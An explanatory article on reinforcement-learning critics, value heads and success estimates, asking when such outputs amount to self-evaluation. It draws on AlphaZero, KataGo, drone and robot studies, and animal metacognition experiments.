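# When a learned value, success or uncertainty estimate counts as self-evaluation

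## Policies, value functions and output heads

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. It is used in training game players, walking robots and many language models. Besides the output that picks actions, such an agent often has a second output, a number that estimates how well things will go from here. Whether that number counts as the agent's judgement of its own chances depends a good deal on how it is used after training, if at all, and designs differ sharply on this.

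In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) trained a small simulated quadrotor to chase another one by camera, with ten seconds to get within 20 centimetres of it. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, to train one network that flies the drone and a second that predicts how much reward the rest of the chase will bring. The second network is "not needed at execution", so removing it after training changes none of the drone's steering commands.

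The chess program is AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained from random play at DeepMind and described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero then searches through possible continuations and uses the estimate to judge the positions it reaches. Wu (2019), whose Go program KataGo uses the same kind of search, points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that if the estimate were replaced with a constant, the search would spread its effort roughly in proportion to the move probabilities, so it would add very little to them. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) measured AlphaZero's Elo rating at 2470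 with search and 1777 when it played from the move probabilities alone. At that gap, the weaker side should expect about 2% of the points. They switched off the whole search, so the difference is only a rough guide to how much weaker AlphaZero would be without the value estimate.

Removing the estimate after training would therefore change one agent's moves but not the other's, even though the two estimates are trained in rather similar ways. Explaining why requires some terminology.

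### Policy, return and value

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ (such as a board position or a camera image), takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_{t+1}$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the agents discussed here, a neural network computes the policy. When one observation doesn't contain enough information, as when the fleeing drone leaves the camera frame, the policy also depends on a memory of earlier time steps.

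The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight later rewards get in training. Louette and colleagues chose 0.999 for one of their two arenas. Their drone issues 25 commands a second, so a capture ten seconds away is 250 steps away and keeps about 78% of its weight, compared with 8% at a factor of 0.99.

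The action that earns the most immediate reward may not lead to the highest return. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that provides network service and is running low on battery. Hovering over a crowd of users earns the most reward now, but flying off to recharge may earn more over the mission.

A *state value* is the return to expect from a state if the agent goes on acting with policy $\pi$. An *action value* is the return to expect if the agent first takes a particular action and then goes on with $\pi$:

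$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid \text{state } s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid \text{state } s,\ \text{first action } a\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen under the policy. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If going left is worth 10 and going right is worth 2, and the policy goes left three times in four, the state is worth 8. The superscript $\pi$ shows that the value depends on the policy. A worse policy would give the same state a lower value, and the best possible policy would give it its highest value, called the optimal value.

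An agent can also act on values without a separate policy output. It can pick the move with the highest action value, or compare the values of the states each move would lead to. Ruoss and colleagues tested AlphaZero's value output in the second way, looking only one move ahead. It reached 1992 Elo, about 200 points higher than the move probabilities alone.

### How a critic learns, and what it is for

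$V^\pi$ is a property of a policy in an environment, and it is too hard to calculate exactly in most problems of interest. An agent therefore uses a learned estimate, $V_\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ is a network's adjustable weights. An estimate trained alongside a policy is called a *critic*.

The simplest way to train a critic goes as follows. Let the agent act for a while with its current policy and record the states and rewards. For each state in the record, add up the discounted rewards that actually followed. Then adjust $\phi$ to shrink the squared error between the critic's output and that sum:

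$$L_{\text{value}} = \big(V_\phi(s_t) - G_t\big)^2$$

Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average return. If a state led to a return of 1 in seven episodes and 0 in three, the best single prediction is 0.7. With enough data, the critic should move towards that value using only the returns, without anyone labelling positions as good or bad.

Observed returns are noisy, though, and they arrive late. Wu notes that in AlphaZero's training an entire game supplies a single win-or-loss result from which to learn the value of all its positions. Many systems therefore replace part of the observed return with the critic's own estimate from a later state, so that the training target becomes $r_{t+1} + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})$. The justification is an identity that the true value function satisfies, the Bellman equation, which Bista writes as

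$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\big]$$

The value of the current state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state the agent reaches next. Training the critic on this estimate, called *bootstrapping*, reduces noise and waiting, but the critic's errors enter its own training targets.

*Actor-critic* learning uses the critic's predictions to train the policy, which is called the actor. After a batch of experience, the algorithm computes each action's advantage, which is the difference between how the action turned out and what the critic predicted in that state. It then makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and those that did worse less probable. For example, a return of 5 makes an action more probable if the critic predicted 2, but less probable if it predicted 9. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman,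 Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which follows this scheme and limits how much the policy can gain from shifting its probabilities in one round of updates.

All of this happens during training. The critic's estimate is used to update the policy's weights, and the policy never needs to receive it. In *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), a paper on a walking robot, the critic takes inputs that the robot will not have outside training, and only the actor is fit for deployment. Language models follow the same pattern. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Besta, Schmidt and colleagues list the critic among the models that PPO-style training uses to assess answers and update weights, but not among those that generate the answers. They add that recent reasoning systems often train without a critic, largely to save memory.

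### One trunk, several heads

The drone's critic is a separate module, whereas AlphaZero computes its move probabilities and its value estimate in one network. Such a network has a *trunk*, the shared layers that turn the input into internal features, and several *heads*, small modules that each compute one kind of output from those features. In KataGo, the trunk is a stack of convolutional layers that process the Go board, and a policy head and a value head take the trunk's output as their input.

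Heads on a common trunk usually learn together, from a single *joint loss*, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\, L_{\text{value}}$$

The weight $c$ sets how much the value error counts relative to the policy term. In PPO the policy term rewards actions with a positive advantage, and Schulman and colleagues also allow for a bonus that keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. AlphaZero's loss also combines a value term and a policy term. The value term is $(z - v)^2$, where $v$ is the predicted result and $z$ the actual one. The policy term, $-\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a)\log p(a)$, pulls the network's move probabilities $p$ towards the proportions in which the search examined the moves. A further small term discourages large network weights.

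Under a joint loss, a head can also affect behaviour without anything reading its output. Training to reduce the value error changes the trunk's weights as well as the value head's, and the policy head reads the same trunk. Learning to predict the result can therefore change which features are available to the policy. Designers can prevent this. In their robotics experiments, Schulman and colleagues gave the policy and critic separate networks, which makes $c$ irrelevant. Louette and colleagues let the critic read the drone's memory but blocked the value error from changing it.

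One of KataGo's outputs exists only for this indirect effect. Wu trained the policy head to predict the opponent's reply as well as the program's own next move. The reply prediction has a weight of 0.15 in the loss and is, in Wu's words, "never actually used for play".

Researchers have several ways of finding out what an output or an internal quantity contributes:

- *Ablation* means removing or disabling one part of a system and measuring what changes. When Wu trained KataGo without the opponent-reply prediction, the program came out 74 Elo points weaker for the same amount of self-play computation, so an output that no move depends on had nevertheless improved the moves.
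- A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute, to test whether they carry some piece of information, such as whether the agent is about to fail. A successful probe shows that the information is there, and leaves open whether the network makes any use of it.
- In a *causal intervention* the researcher changes an activation or an output while the agent is running, for instance by raising its value estimate, and watches what it does next. If its actions change, they depend on that quantity, at least in the situations tested.

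### Kinds of head

People have treated other outputs besides plain value estimates as self-assessment. The most similar is a probability of success. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, the expected return is the probability of success. KataGo's value head does roughly this for Go. It estimates the probabilities of winning and losing, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

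Other heads estimate the spread of possible outcomes. A certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing have the same average value, so some systems predict the whole distribution of outcomes. KataGo, for example, predicts a distribution over the final score margin. An *ensemble* captures a different kind of uncertainty. It consists of several heads or networks trained on the same target from different starting weights or different samples of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where data was plentiful and diverge where it was scarce, so their disagreement serves as a measure of how little experience the agent has of a situation.

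A predicted-error head estimates the error in another output of the same network. *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Růžička, 2023) describes a version from KataGo, in which the network learns to predict the gap between its current evaluation of a position and the evaluations that search will produce there and over the following moves. The search can then give more weight to evaluations with a small predicted gap. Růžička prepared this method for the chess engine CrazyAra but did not test it in play.

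The last type is the halting head, whose output determines whether a network keeps working on a problem or answers now. It affects the network's computation more than the outside world.

The table lists what each kind of head learns to predict and where a designer can send its output. The training target does not determine where the output goes. Any of these heads except the halting head can also be used only during training, as the drone's critic is.

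| Head | Training target | Where the output can go at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar value | Observed return, or next reward plus the discounted value of the next state | Choice between actions; evaluation of positions in a search |
| Success probability | 1 if the attempt succeeded, 0 if it failed | Evaluation of positions in a search; a threshold for resigning, aborting or asking for help |
| Ensemble | The same target for every member, with different starting weights or data | Disagreement as a bonus for exploring, or as a reason for caution |
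| Return distribution | The spread of observed returns, often sorted into bins | The average, for choosing actions; the bad tail, for avoiding risk |
| Predicted error | The gap between the network's present estimate and a later or better-informed one | The weight a search gives to each evaluation; where to spend more computation |
| Halting | Depends on the design: for example, whether the current answer is right, or task error plus a charge for each extra step | The decision to stop computing or to continue |

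## What would make an internal estimate a self-evaluation

If an agent has a success head, an output that predicts its success, and the predictions are accurate, one could argue that the agent evaluates itself and acts on the result.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion about how the agent acts is false, because neither premise covers what the agent does with the output. Even if the pursuit drone's critic predicted the rest of the chase perfectly, the steering commands wouldn't depend on its predictions.

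A number can predict an agent's success without being an estimate of that agent's chances. A head trained on the records of a thousand different maze-running robots could learn which mazes robots usually finish. Its output would correlate with the success of almost any one robot, because hard mazes are hard for most of them. But if one robot then damaged a wheel, its chances of finishing would fall and the output would not change.

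### Three conditions

Closing these gaps gives three conditions for calling an estimate a self-evaluation that guides action:

- **Own prospects.** The estimate concerns how well this agent will do, with its present policy and abilities. If the agent gets worse while the task stays the same, the estimate should fall, at least once it has had new experience to learn from.
- **Accuracy.** Stated probabilities should match observed frequencies (calibration), and the estimate should separate the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail (discrimination). An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and outputs 70% every time has perfect calibration and no discrimination, so the number can't help it choose between tasks.
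- **Use.** The agent's choices depend on the estimate at run time, in the appropriate direction.

The use condition is a claim about cause and effect, so a causal intervention can test it. For an estimate $\hat p$, a situation $x$ and an action $a$, it requires that

$$P(a \mid x,\ \text{set } \hat p = 0.2) \neq P(a \mid x,\ \text{set } \hat p = 0.9)$$

An agent that uses its estimate backwards, attempting tasks it will probably fail and declining ones it would pass, also satisfies this inequality, so the direction of the estimate's effect matters. A low estimate should favour actions that are more useful when failure is likely, such as declining, asking for help or trying another route.

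A thermostat's temperature estimate meets two of the conditions but not the third. It is accurate, and the thermostat uses it to switch the heating on and off. But it is about the room, and would be the same if the boiler were broken and the thermostat could not heat it. Some heating controllers also learn how long their building takes to warm up, so they can start early enough to reach the set temperature by morning. That estimate is about the controller's own prospects of success, so it meets all three conditions, in a very modest way. Quite simple machines can do this, and it does not imply that they are conscious.

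A delivery robot that can't handle rain might carry an accurate weather forecast that it doesn't use. The forecast would correlate with the robot's success. If an engineer connects the forecast to the robot's planner and the robot then stays in on wet days, the forecast meets the use condition. But it is still about the weather, and it would be the same for a waterproof robot. To estimate its own chance of success, the robot would also need something like a record of how often it fails in the rain.

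A chess clock is a harder case because it measures something that belongs to the player. Chess programs read their remaining time and play faster when it runs low. But the same thirty seconds is ample for a program one move from checkmate and very little for one with forty moves still to make. The remaining time is therefore only one input to an estimate of the player's prospects, and the program has to supply the others.

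### Declining a test and betting on an answer

Psychologists encountered this problem when studying *metacognition*, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, in animals. Unlike people, animals can't report how sure they are, so experimenters look for behaviour that would benefit the animal only if it had some estimate of its own success.

In an *opt-out test*, the animal can decline a question. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* describes a version with rhesus monkeys, first published in 2001. The monkey studies an image, and after a wait, the test is to pick it out from a set. On some trials, after the wait but before the set appears, the monkey can choose to take the test, with a favourite food for a correct answer, or decline it for a guaranteed but less attractive food. On other trials it has to take the test.

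The evidence comes from comparing a monkey's accuracy on the tests it accepts with its accuracy on compulsory tests. Suppose a monkey remembers the image 60% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. It would get about 70% of compulsory tests right. If it declined tests at random, it would also get about 70% of its accepted tests right, but if it declined exactly when it had forgotten, it would get them all right. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on compulsory ones. They also declined more often after longer waits, and nearly always when there had been no image to remember.

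In a *wagering test*, the subject judges its answer after giving it. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Kornell, Son and Terrace showed rhesus monkeys six pictures, then nine at once, only one of which came from the earlier six. The monkey touched the picture it recognised and then chose one of two icons. The high-confidence icon gave a large reward $R$ for a correct answer and nothing for an error. The low-confidence icon gave a small reward $r$ either way. A monkey whose answer is right with probability $p$ gains more on average from the high-confidence icon when $pR > r$, or $p > r/R$. If the large reward were three times the small one, the monkey should bet high whenever its chance of being right was better than one in three. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors, before receiving any feedback.

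Hampton sets four criteria for metacognition in a broad sense: a primary behaviour that experimenters can score, variation in performance, a secondary behaviour such as declining the task or betting on the result, and a measured correlation between performance and the secondary behaviour. Several species meet these criteria, though pigeons have not done so reliably. Artificial agents that decline tasks or hand them over could in principle meet them too. The criteria don't specify what produces the correlation.

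### Can reward learning explain the results?

The earliest animal study of this kind, which J. D. Smith and colleagues published in 1995, shows why the question is hard to settle. A dolphin learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip the trial and hear an easy tone instead. The dolphin skipped mostly when the tone was just below 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes.

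As Hampton points out, the pitch of the tone could explain this. Suppose that near 2,100 hertz either answer has earned the dolphin a fish about half the time, while skipping has reliably led to a fish a little later. An animal that had learned the average reward for each paddle at each pitch would skip the difficult tones, whether or not it registered being unsure.

Couchman, Coutinho, Beran and Smith tried to rule this out in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*. Monkeys and humans received feedback only after finishing a whole block of trials, and in rearranged order, so that no reward directly followed any one response. Both species still declined the most difficult trials. Le Pelley (2012) replied in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* with simulations in which a simple reinforcement learner, with no component for monitoring its own uncertainty, reproduced the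 main findings.

Hampton's way of dealing with the objection is to list the rival explanations and design each one out:

- The animal may respond to *environmental cues*, such as pitch. If it immediately declines the right trials with new stimuli, the old cues can't be responsible.
- It may respond to *its own behaviour*, for instance by betting low after a slow answer. Asking for the judgement before the test appears removes most such cues.
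- The two responses may *compete*. An animal with no strong pull towards any answer will press the "decline" button more often simply because nothing else wins. Offering the two responses at different times prevents this.

Hampton would consider introspection, meaning privileged access to one's own mental state, only after excluding these alternatives. The dolphin study excludes none of them. In the wagering study, the animal could have used its own behaviour as a cue, since slow responses accompanied both errors and small bets. The opt-out test with the 2001 design excludes the alternatives best, because the monkeys decided whether to opt out before seeing the choices and coped with new images each day. Hampton called even the conclusion from that design tentative, but Hampton (2019) later held that some monkey metacognition does appear to rest on introspection.

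More recent work mostly supports metacognition in monkeys. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (2024) reports a test in which the animals could look for a reward before choosing, and looking was sometimes easier and sometimes harder. If looking were a learned habit, making it harder should reduce it equally whether or not the monkey already knew where the reward was. Of nine monkeys that looked selectively, five cut back mainly on looking when they already knew, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), a review of the field, reports a consensus that low-level associative learning can't fully explain the behaviour of apes and some macaques. The evidence on capuchin monkeys remains unclear.

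The associative objection does not rule out self-evaluation. The learned payoff of a paddle at 2,090 hertz is an action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$. It reflects this dolphin's own record, and a dolphin with sharper hearing would have learned a higher one. If it is accurate and determines which paddle the dolphin presses, it meets all three conditions for self-evaluation on the tones the dolphin knows. The objection does undermine the inference from behaviour to a general estimate of success that would carry over to new problems. Behaviour can't even establish that an estimate exists, since training could produce a policy that maps certain tones directly to "skip". In an artificial agent, researchers can also look for an estimate in the internal computations.

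Hampton's distinction between public and private information also helps with the own-prospects condition. A psychologist's friend can judge about as well as the psychologist whether the psychologist could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, but the psychologist is better placed to judge whether they remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. If an estimate predicts an agent's success no better than an outsider could from the task alone, it may well be an estimate of the task's difficulty.

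### Three models of confidence

If an agent does compute confidence in its own choice, the information could come from several places. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare three models for a simple task. Something moves left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$), and the subject receives a noisy internal signal $X_{act}$ and responds "right" if it is above zero. Confidence $z$ is the probability that the response $a$ was correct, given a signal $X_{conf}$ that may or may not be the one behind the response:

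$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{conf}, a)$$

In the *first-order* model the two signals are identical. If the noise is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ and both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and a signal of 0.5, the subject responds "right" with 73% confidence. The formula never gives a confidence below 50%, because any evidence that favoured "left" would already have changed the response. So a first-order system can't conclude that it has probably just made a mistake, even when it is unsure.

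The *post-decisional* model adds evidence that arrives after the response, so $X_{conf} = X_{act} + X_{new}$. If the new evidence in the same example is −1.5, the total is −1, and confidence in "right" drops to about 12%. In laboratory tasks, people do notice errors soon after responding, sometimes without feedback.

In the *second-order* model, the part of the system that rates confidence doesn't see the signal behind the response at all. It has a separate signal, correlated with the other to a degree $\rho$, and it sees which response the system made. From these it infers how the decision probably came about, much as one person might judge another's answer:

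$$P(d \mid X_{conf}, a) \propto P(d \mid X_{conf})\; P(a \mid X_{conf}, d)$$

The factor $P(d \mid X_{conf})$ is the probability that the world is in state $d$, given the rater's own evidence. The other factor is the probability that the decision-maker would respond as it did in that state, which depends on how reliable the rater takes the decision-maker to be. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, confidence is about 70% even when the rater's evidence is neutral, because the decision-maker is usually right. If the rater's and decision-maker's signals are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order one.

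All three models predict that, as the evidence gets stronger, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors, so finding this pattern does little to show which model is right. Unlike the other two, the second-order model predicts that people will separate their right answers from their wrong ones better if they rate confidence after responding, because the response itself is informative. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two experiments with that result. The model also predicts lower confidence overall after a response, but this appeared in only one of the experiments.

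A neural network classifier that picks the most probable answer and treats that probability as its confidence is first-order. Its confidence can be well calibrated, and the surrounding system can use it, but the classifier will never assign a higher probability to another answer than to the one it chose. To catch its own errors, it needs further evidence or a separate source of evidence.

### Switching off confidence in rats

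The behavioural tests show that an animal's choices follow its chances of success. To show that an internal estimate is responsible, an experimenter has to disrupt the estimate without affecting the skill. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) did this in rats (*Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*).

A rat sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a left or right port, depending on which odour was stronger. The mixtures ranged from an easy 80:20 to an impossible 50:50. If the rat was right, water arrived after a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it was wrong, no water came, and the rat eventually gave up and started a new trial. The experimenters also withheld water on 10–15% of correct trials, so they could measure how long rats would wait after correct choices as well as after errors.

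The wait is a wager, paid in time. At each moment the rat should stay only if the chance of water in the next instant exceeds what it could earn by leaving. Lak and colleagues derive the best waiting time from the rat's confidence $C$, the time constant of the delays $\tau$ (1.5 seconds) and the average reward rate $\kappa$ it gives up by staying:

$$WT = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

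If a rat could earn a drop every 7.5 seconds on average, it should wait about 5.4 seconds when 90% confident and 2.7 seconds when 60% confident. Ten rats behaved much as the model predicts, and their accuracy rose from chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest. For the same mixture, they waited longer after correct choices than after errors. The odour's difficulty alone can't explain that difference, so the waits reflected something about how the particular decision had gone. Slow responding probably doesn't explain it either, since the time rats spent sniffing hardly varied with the mixture. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (2019) also found that rats' waiting times reflected confidence much more faithfully than their reaction times did.

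Lak and colleagues then implanted nine rats with thin tubes aimed at the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain where earlier recordings had shown signals of confidence. On alternate test days, they used the tubes to deliver muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The four rats whose tubes were in the right place completed 11,106 trials with the drug and 24,032 without it.

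With the region silenced, these rats chose the correct port as often as before, and their average wait did not change significantly. But their waits followed their chances of being right much less closely, growing shorter after correct choices and longer after errors. An index of how well waiting time separated correct choices from errors fell significantly in all four animals. A general loss of motivation should have shortened every wait. The rats with misplaced tubes served as a control. In three, the drug missed the target region and changed neither accuracy nor waiting. In two, it also reached a neighbouring area that processes smell, and their accuracy fell.

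Four rats is a small sample, and one of them did show a change in average wait. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the orbitofrontal cortex computes confidence or receives it from elsewhere. Still, the dissociation is very clear, because the rats kept their skill and their tendency to wait while the connection between waiting and being right was badly weakened. A similarly selective effect would be the most useful result of removing a value head from a neural network, because a network that gets worse at everything could have lost almost any function. Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, later found neurons in the same region that carry confidence across different senses and kinds of behaviour, so the signal is less likely to be specific to odours or to waiting.

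### Does the agent have to represent itself?

Some philosophers would accept all of this and still deny that the rat evaluates itself. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, reject the purely associative account of animals, but they also argue that a process can control or monitor another without being *about* it. Attention controls perception, for example, but attending to a noise does not involve a thought about hearing. They count "the left-hand line is longer" as a thought about the world, and only something like "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" as metacognition.

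On one account, opting out reflects an appraisal of risk. A macaque facing a difficult choice expects a probable time-out, the dull pause that follows an error, and prefers the option that leads straight to the next trial. Part of the evidence comes from capuchins, which made no adaptive use of the opt-out when there were two answers and a guess was right half the time, but began to do so when there were six answers and a guess was right less than one time in five. That fits the risk account, although an animal that monitored its own uncertainty would also have had more reason to opt out.

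Carruthers and Williams put more weight on a 2019 study they did with Nicholson and others. Adults took an opt-out test modelled on those used with animals and also explicitly rated their confidence. If both drew on the same self-knowledge, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was close to zero. Autistic participants matched the others on the opt-out test but did worse on the explicit ratings. This is decent evidence that declining a question and reporting one's confidence are different abilities, though Carruthers and Williams concede that both could still be forms of metacognition.

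Subias and colleagues describe *procedural* metacognition, a view they associate with Koriat and the philosopher Joëlle Proust, in which feelings of knowing or uncertainty guide behaviour without any concept of a mind. They cite experiments in which monkeys with impaired prefrontal function still had the relevant memory or perception but judged it badly. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020) interprets such results more cautiously, as suggesting some second-order computation that may be automatic and that simple reward learning could have produced. O'Neill (2025) gives a more demanding account, describing metacognition as judging the plausibility of propositions about a model of one's own cognition.

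Fleming and Daw's second-order model falls between these positions. It needs estimates of how noisy the decision-maker is and how closely the two signals agree, which together amount to a small model of the system's own reliability. But these estimates include nothing like the thought "I", and the same calculation could be used to judge someone else.

The three conditions don't require a representation of oneself as such. A critic that learns from one agent's returns can be accurate about that agent even if nothing inside it represents the agent, and a policy can act sensibly on its output. Carruthers and Williams would call this risk appraisal, but the label makes little difference to predicting what the agent will do. An explicit estimate of one's own reliability could matter when abilities change. A robot with such an estimate might lower its expectations in every situation soon after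 damaging a wheel, whereas a robot with only a separate learned value for each situation may have to fail in many of them before its estimates become accurate again.

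## Whose success a value function predicts

A critic learns to predict a quantity that depends on how well its agent acts, so it is a natural candidate for an estimate of the agent's own prospects. Writing out the average in the Bellman equation shows where the agent's skill comes in:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\big]$$

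The agent's skill enters through the factor $\pi(a \mid s)$, which is why this is called the *on-policy value*. In the equation for the *optimal value*, $V^*(s) = \max_\pi V^\pi(s)$, a maximum replaces the agent's choices:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average, if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, of the next reward plus the discounted optimal value of the next state. The optimal value depends only on the rewards and on what each action leads to, not on any particular policy, so it is the same for a beginner and an expert with the same body and task.

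Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a gap. Landing the jump gives a reward of 1, falling gives 0, and either outcome ends the attempt. One robot lands 90% of its jumps, and another, with the same body but a worse policy, lands 50%. The same state has a value of 0.9 for the first robot and 0.5 for the second. A policy that always landed the jump would get 1, so the optimal value is 1 for both.

The difference matters when the robots have an alternative, such as a slow bridge that always gives a reward of 0.7. The first robot should jump and the second should take the bridge. A critic trained on each robot's own jumps would lead both to the right choice. An estimate of the optimal value would lead both to jump, and the second robot would fall half the time.

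### The impaired jumper

If we now freeze the first robot's weights, including its critic's, and add random noise to its leg motors until it lands only half its jumps, its chance of success drops to that of the second robot. But its critic still outputs 0.9, because it receives the same view of the gap as before and the noise is not in its input. If the robot uses this number to choose between the jump and the bridge, it will keep jumping and lose 0.2 per attempt on average.

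The critic responds to some effects of the noise. Its output drops once the robot is tumbling, because tumbling ended badly during training. (The noise may also push the robot into states it rarely visited in training, where critics can be wrong for other reasons.) But when the robot is back at the edge for another attempt, the output is 0.9 again, no matter how many times the robot has just fallen. An ordinary critic doesn't track the robot's current competence, because its weights reflect how the robot performed in training.

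Robots do wear out in roughly this way. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, model the damage as a gap between the action $a_t$ that the policy commands and the action $a_t^e$ that the body carries out:

$$a_t^e = h_t \odot a_t$$

The vector $h_t$ holds one number per joint, from 1 for a healthy joint to 0 for a dead one, and $\odot$ multiplies each joint's command by its number. A knee with a health of 0.6 delivers 60% of what the policy commands. The policy $\pi$ is the same function as before the damage, but its value changes because the same commands now have different effects. The optimal value can fall too, since even the best controller may be unable to land every jump with damaged legs.

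Training on damaged robots doesn't solve the problem if the critic still can't distinguish them from healthy ones. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports a related result for an agent that learned to balance a pole on a cart under two strengths of gravity, one five times the other. A critic with no information about the gravity gave the starting state a value between the two correct ones, while a critic with a separate head for each setting learned separate values. If the jumper's noise had been on in half of its training attempts, an ordinary critic would output about 0.7, too low for the healthy robot and too high for the impaired one.

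### Giving the critic a memory

A recurrent critic, which carries information forward from earlier time steps, could take the robot's recent falls into account. Suppose it trained on equal numbers of healthy and noisy robots. Before the first jump, its best estimate of the chance of success is 0.7. Noisy robots fall on 50% of jumps and healthy ones on 10%, so after one fall the probability that this robot is noisy rises to 5/6, and the best estimate for the next jump drops to 0.57. After a second fall, it drops to about 0.52. If the robot had instead landed its first three jumps, the estimate would have risen from 0.7 to 0.84. The critic's weights stay fixed throughout.

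This works only if training included similar impairments and the memory carries over from one attempt to the next. Many training set-ups clear it at the start of each episode, which would erase the record of the falls.

The joint-health system makes this sort of memory explicit. A small network estimates the health of every joint from the last ten steps of commands and observations, and passes the estimate to both the policy and the critic. In simulation, a two-legged robot with damaged joints earned an average return of 52.1 on flat ground with this system, compared with 16.9 for a controller trained on the same kinds of damage without a health estimate and 14.9 for one never trained on damage. The critic's output can now fall when a joint weakens, but the robot acts on the health estimate, not on that output. The health estimate describes the robot's own body but not whether a particular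 gap is too wide, and like the chess clock, it is one input to an estimate of success.

A robot can also cope with damage without estimating its chances of success. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026), in *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, trained a simulated floating platform with eight thrusters, some of which failed or jammed. During training, the critic, unlike the jumper's, received the true condition of every thruster. The policy received no fault information, and only the policy runs after training. With four faulty thrusters, it reached the target in 70.2% of attempts, compared with 82.4% for a policy that received fault information and 4.8% for one trained without faults. A version without memory reached it in 66.4%. So good performance under damage is weak evidence that an agent monitors its own competence.

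### Continued training and the critic's lag

The most obvious remedy is to let the critic go on learning. In the simplest case it keeps a single number for the edge of the gap and moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new result $G$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(G - V)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the impaired robot's estimate falls from 0.9 to about 0.55 on average after twenty jumps. Each success or failure continues to move it, so it keeps fluctuating around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.04, but the estimate still averages about 0.83 after twenty jumps. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) analyses this trade-off between responsiveness and noise, and points out that it arises even in an unchanging environment, because the policy changes during training.

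That is the usual situation in actor-critic learning, where every update to the actor changes which states the agent visits and what return it can expect from them. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) therefore describes learning the critic as "a tracking problem". If the agent is improving, the critic will tend to underestimate returns. For example, if the robot's success rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point per jump, the estimate from the rule above will eventually lag by $0.001/\alpha$, which is one percentage point with $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten with $\alpha = 0.01$.

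Freezing the critic while the agent keeps learning makes the mismatch worse. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) tested this with critics that write feedback for language-model agents rather than predict returns. In a simulated online shop, agents with a frozen critic did well early in training but later fell behind agents whose critic was also learning.

One way to avoid a changing target is to train the critic to predict the optimal value, which stays the same as the policy changes. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) does this to speed up learning. It would make the critic less suited to self-evaluation, because the value it predicts would no longer depend on the agent's skill.

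### Value functions that take the policy as input

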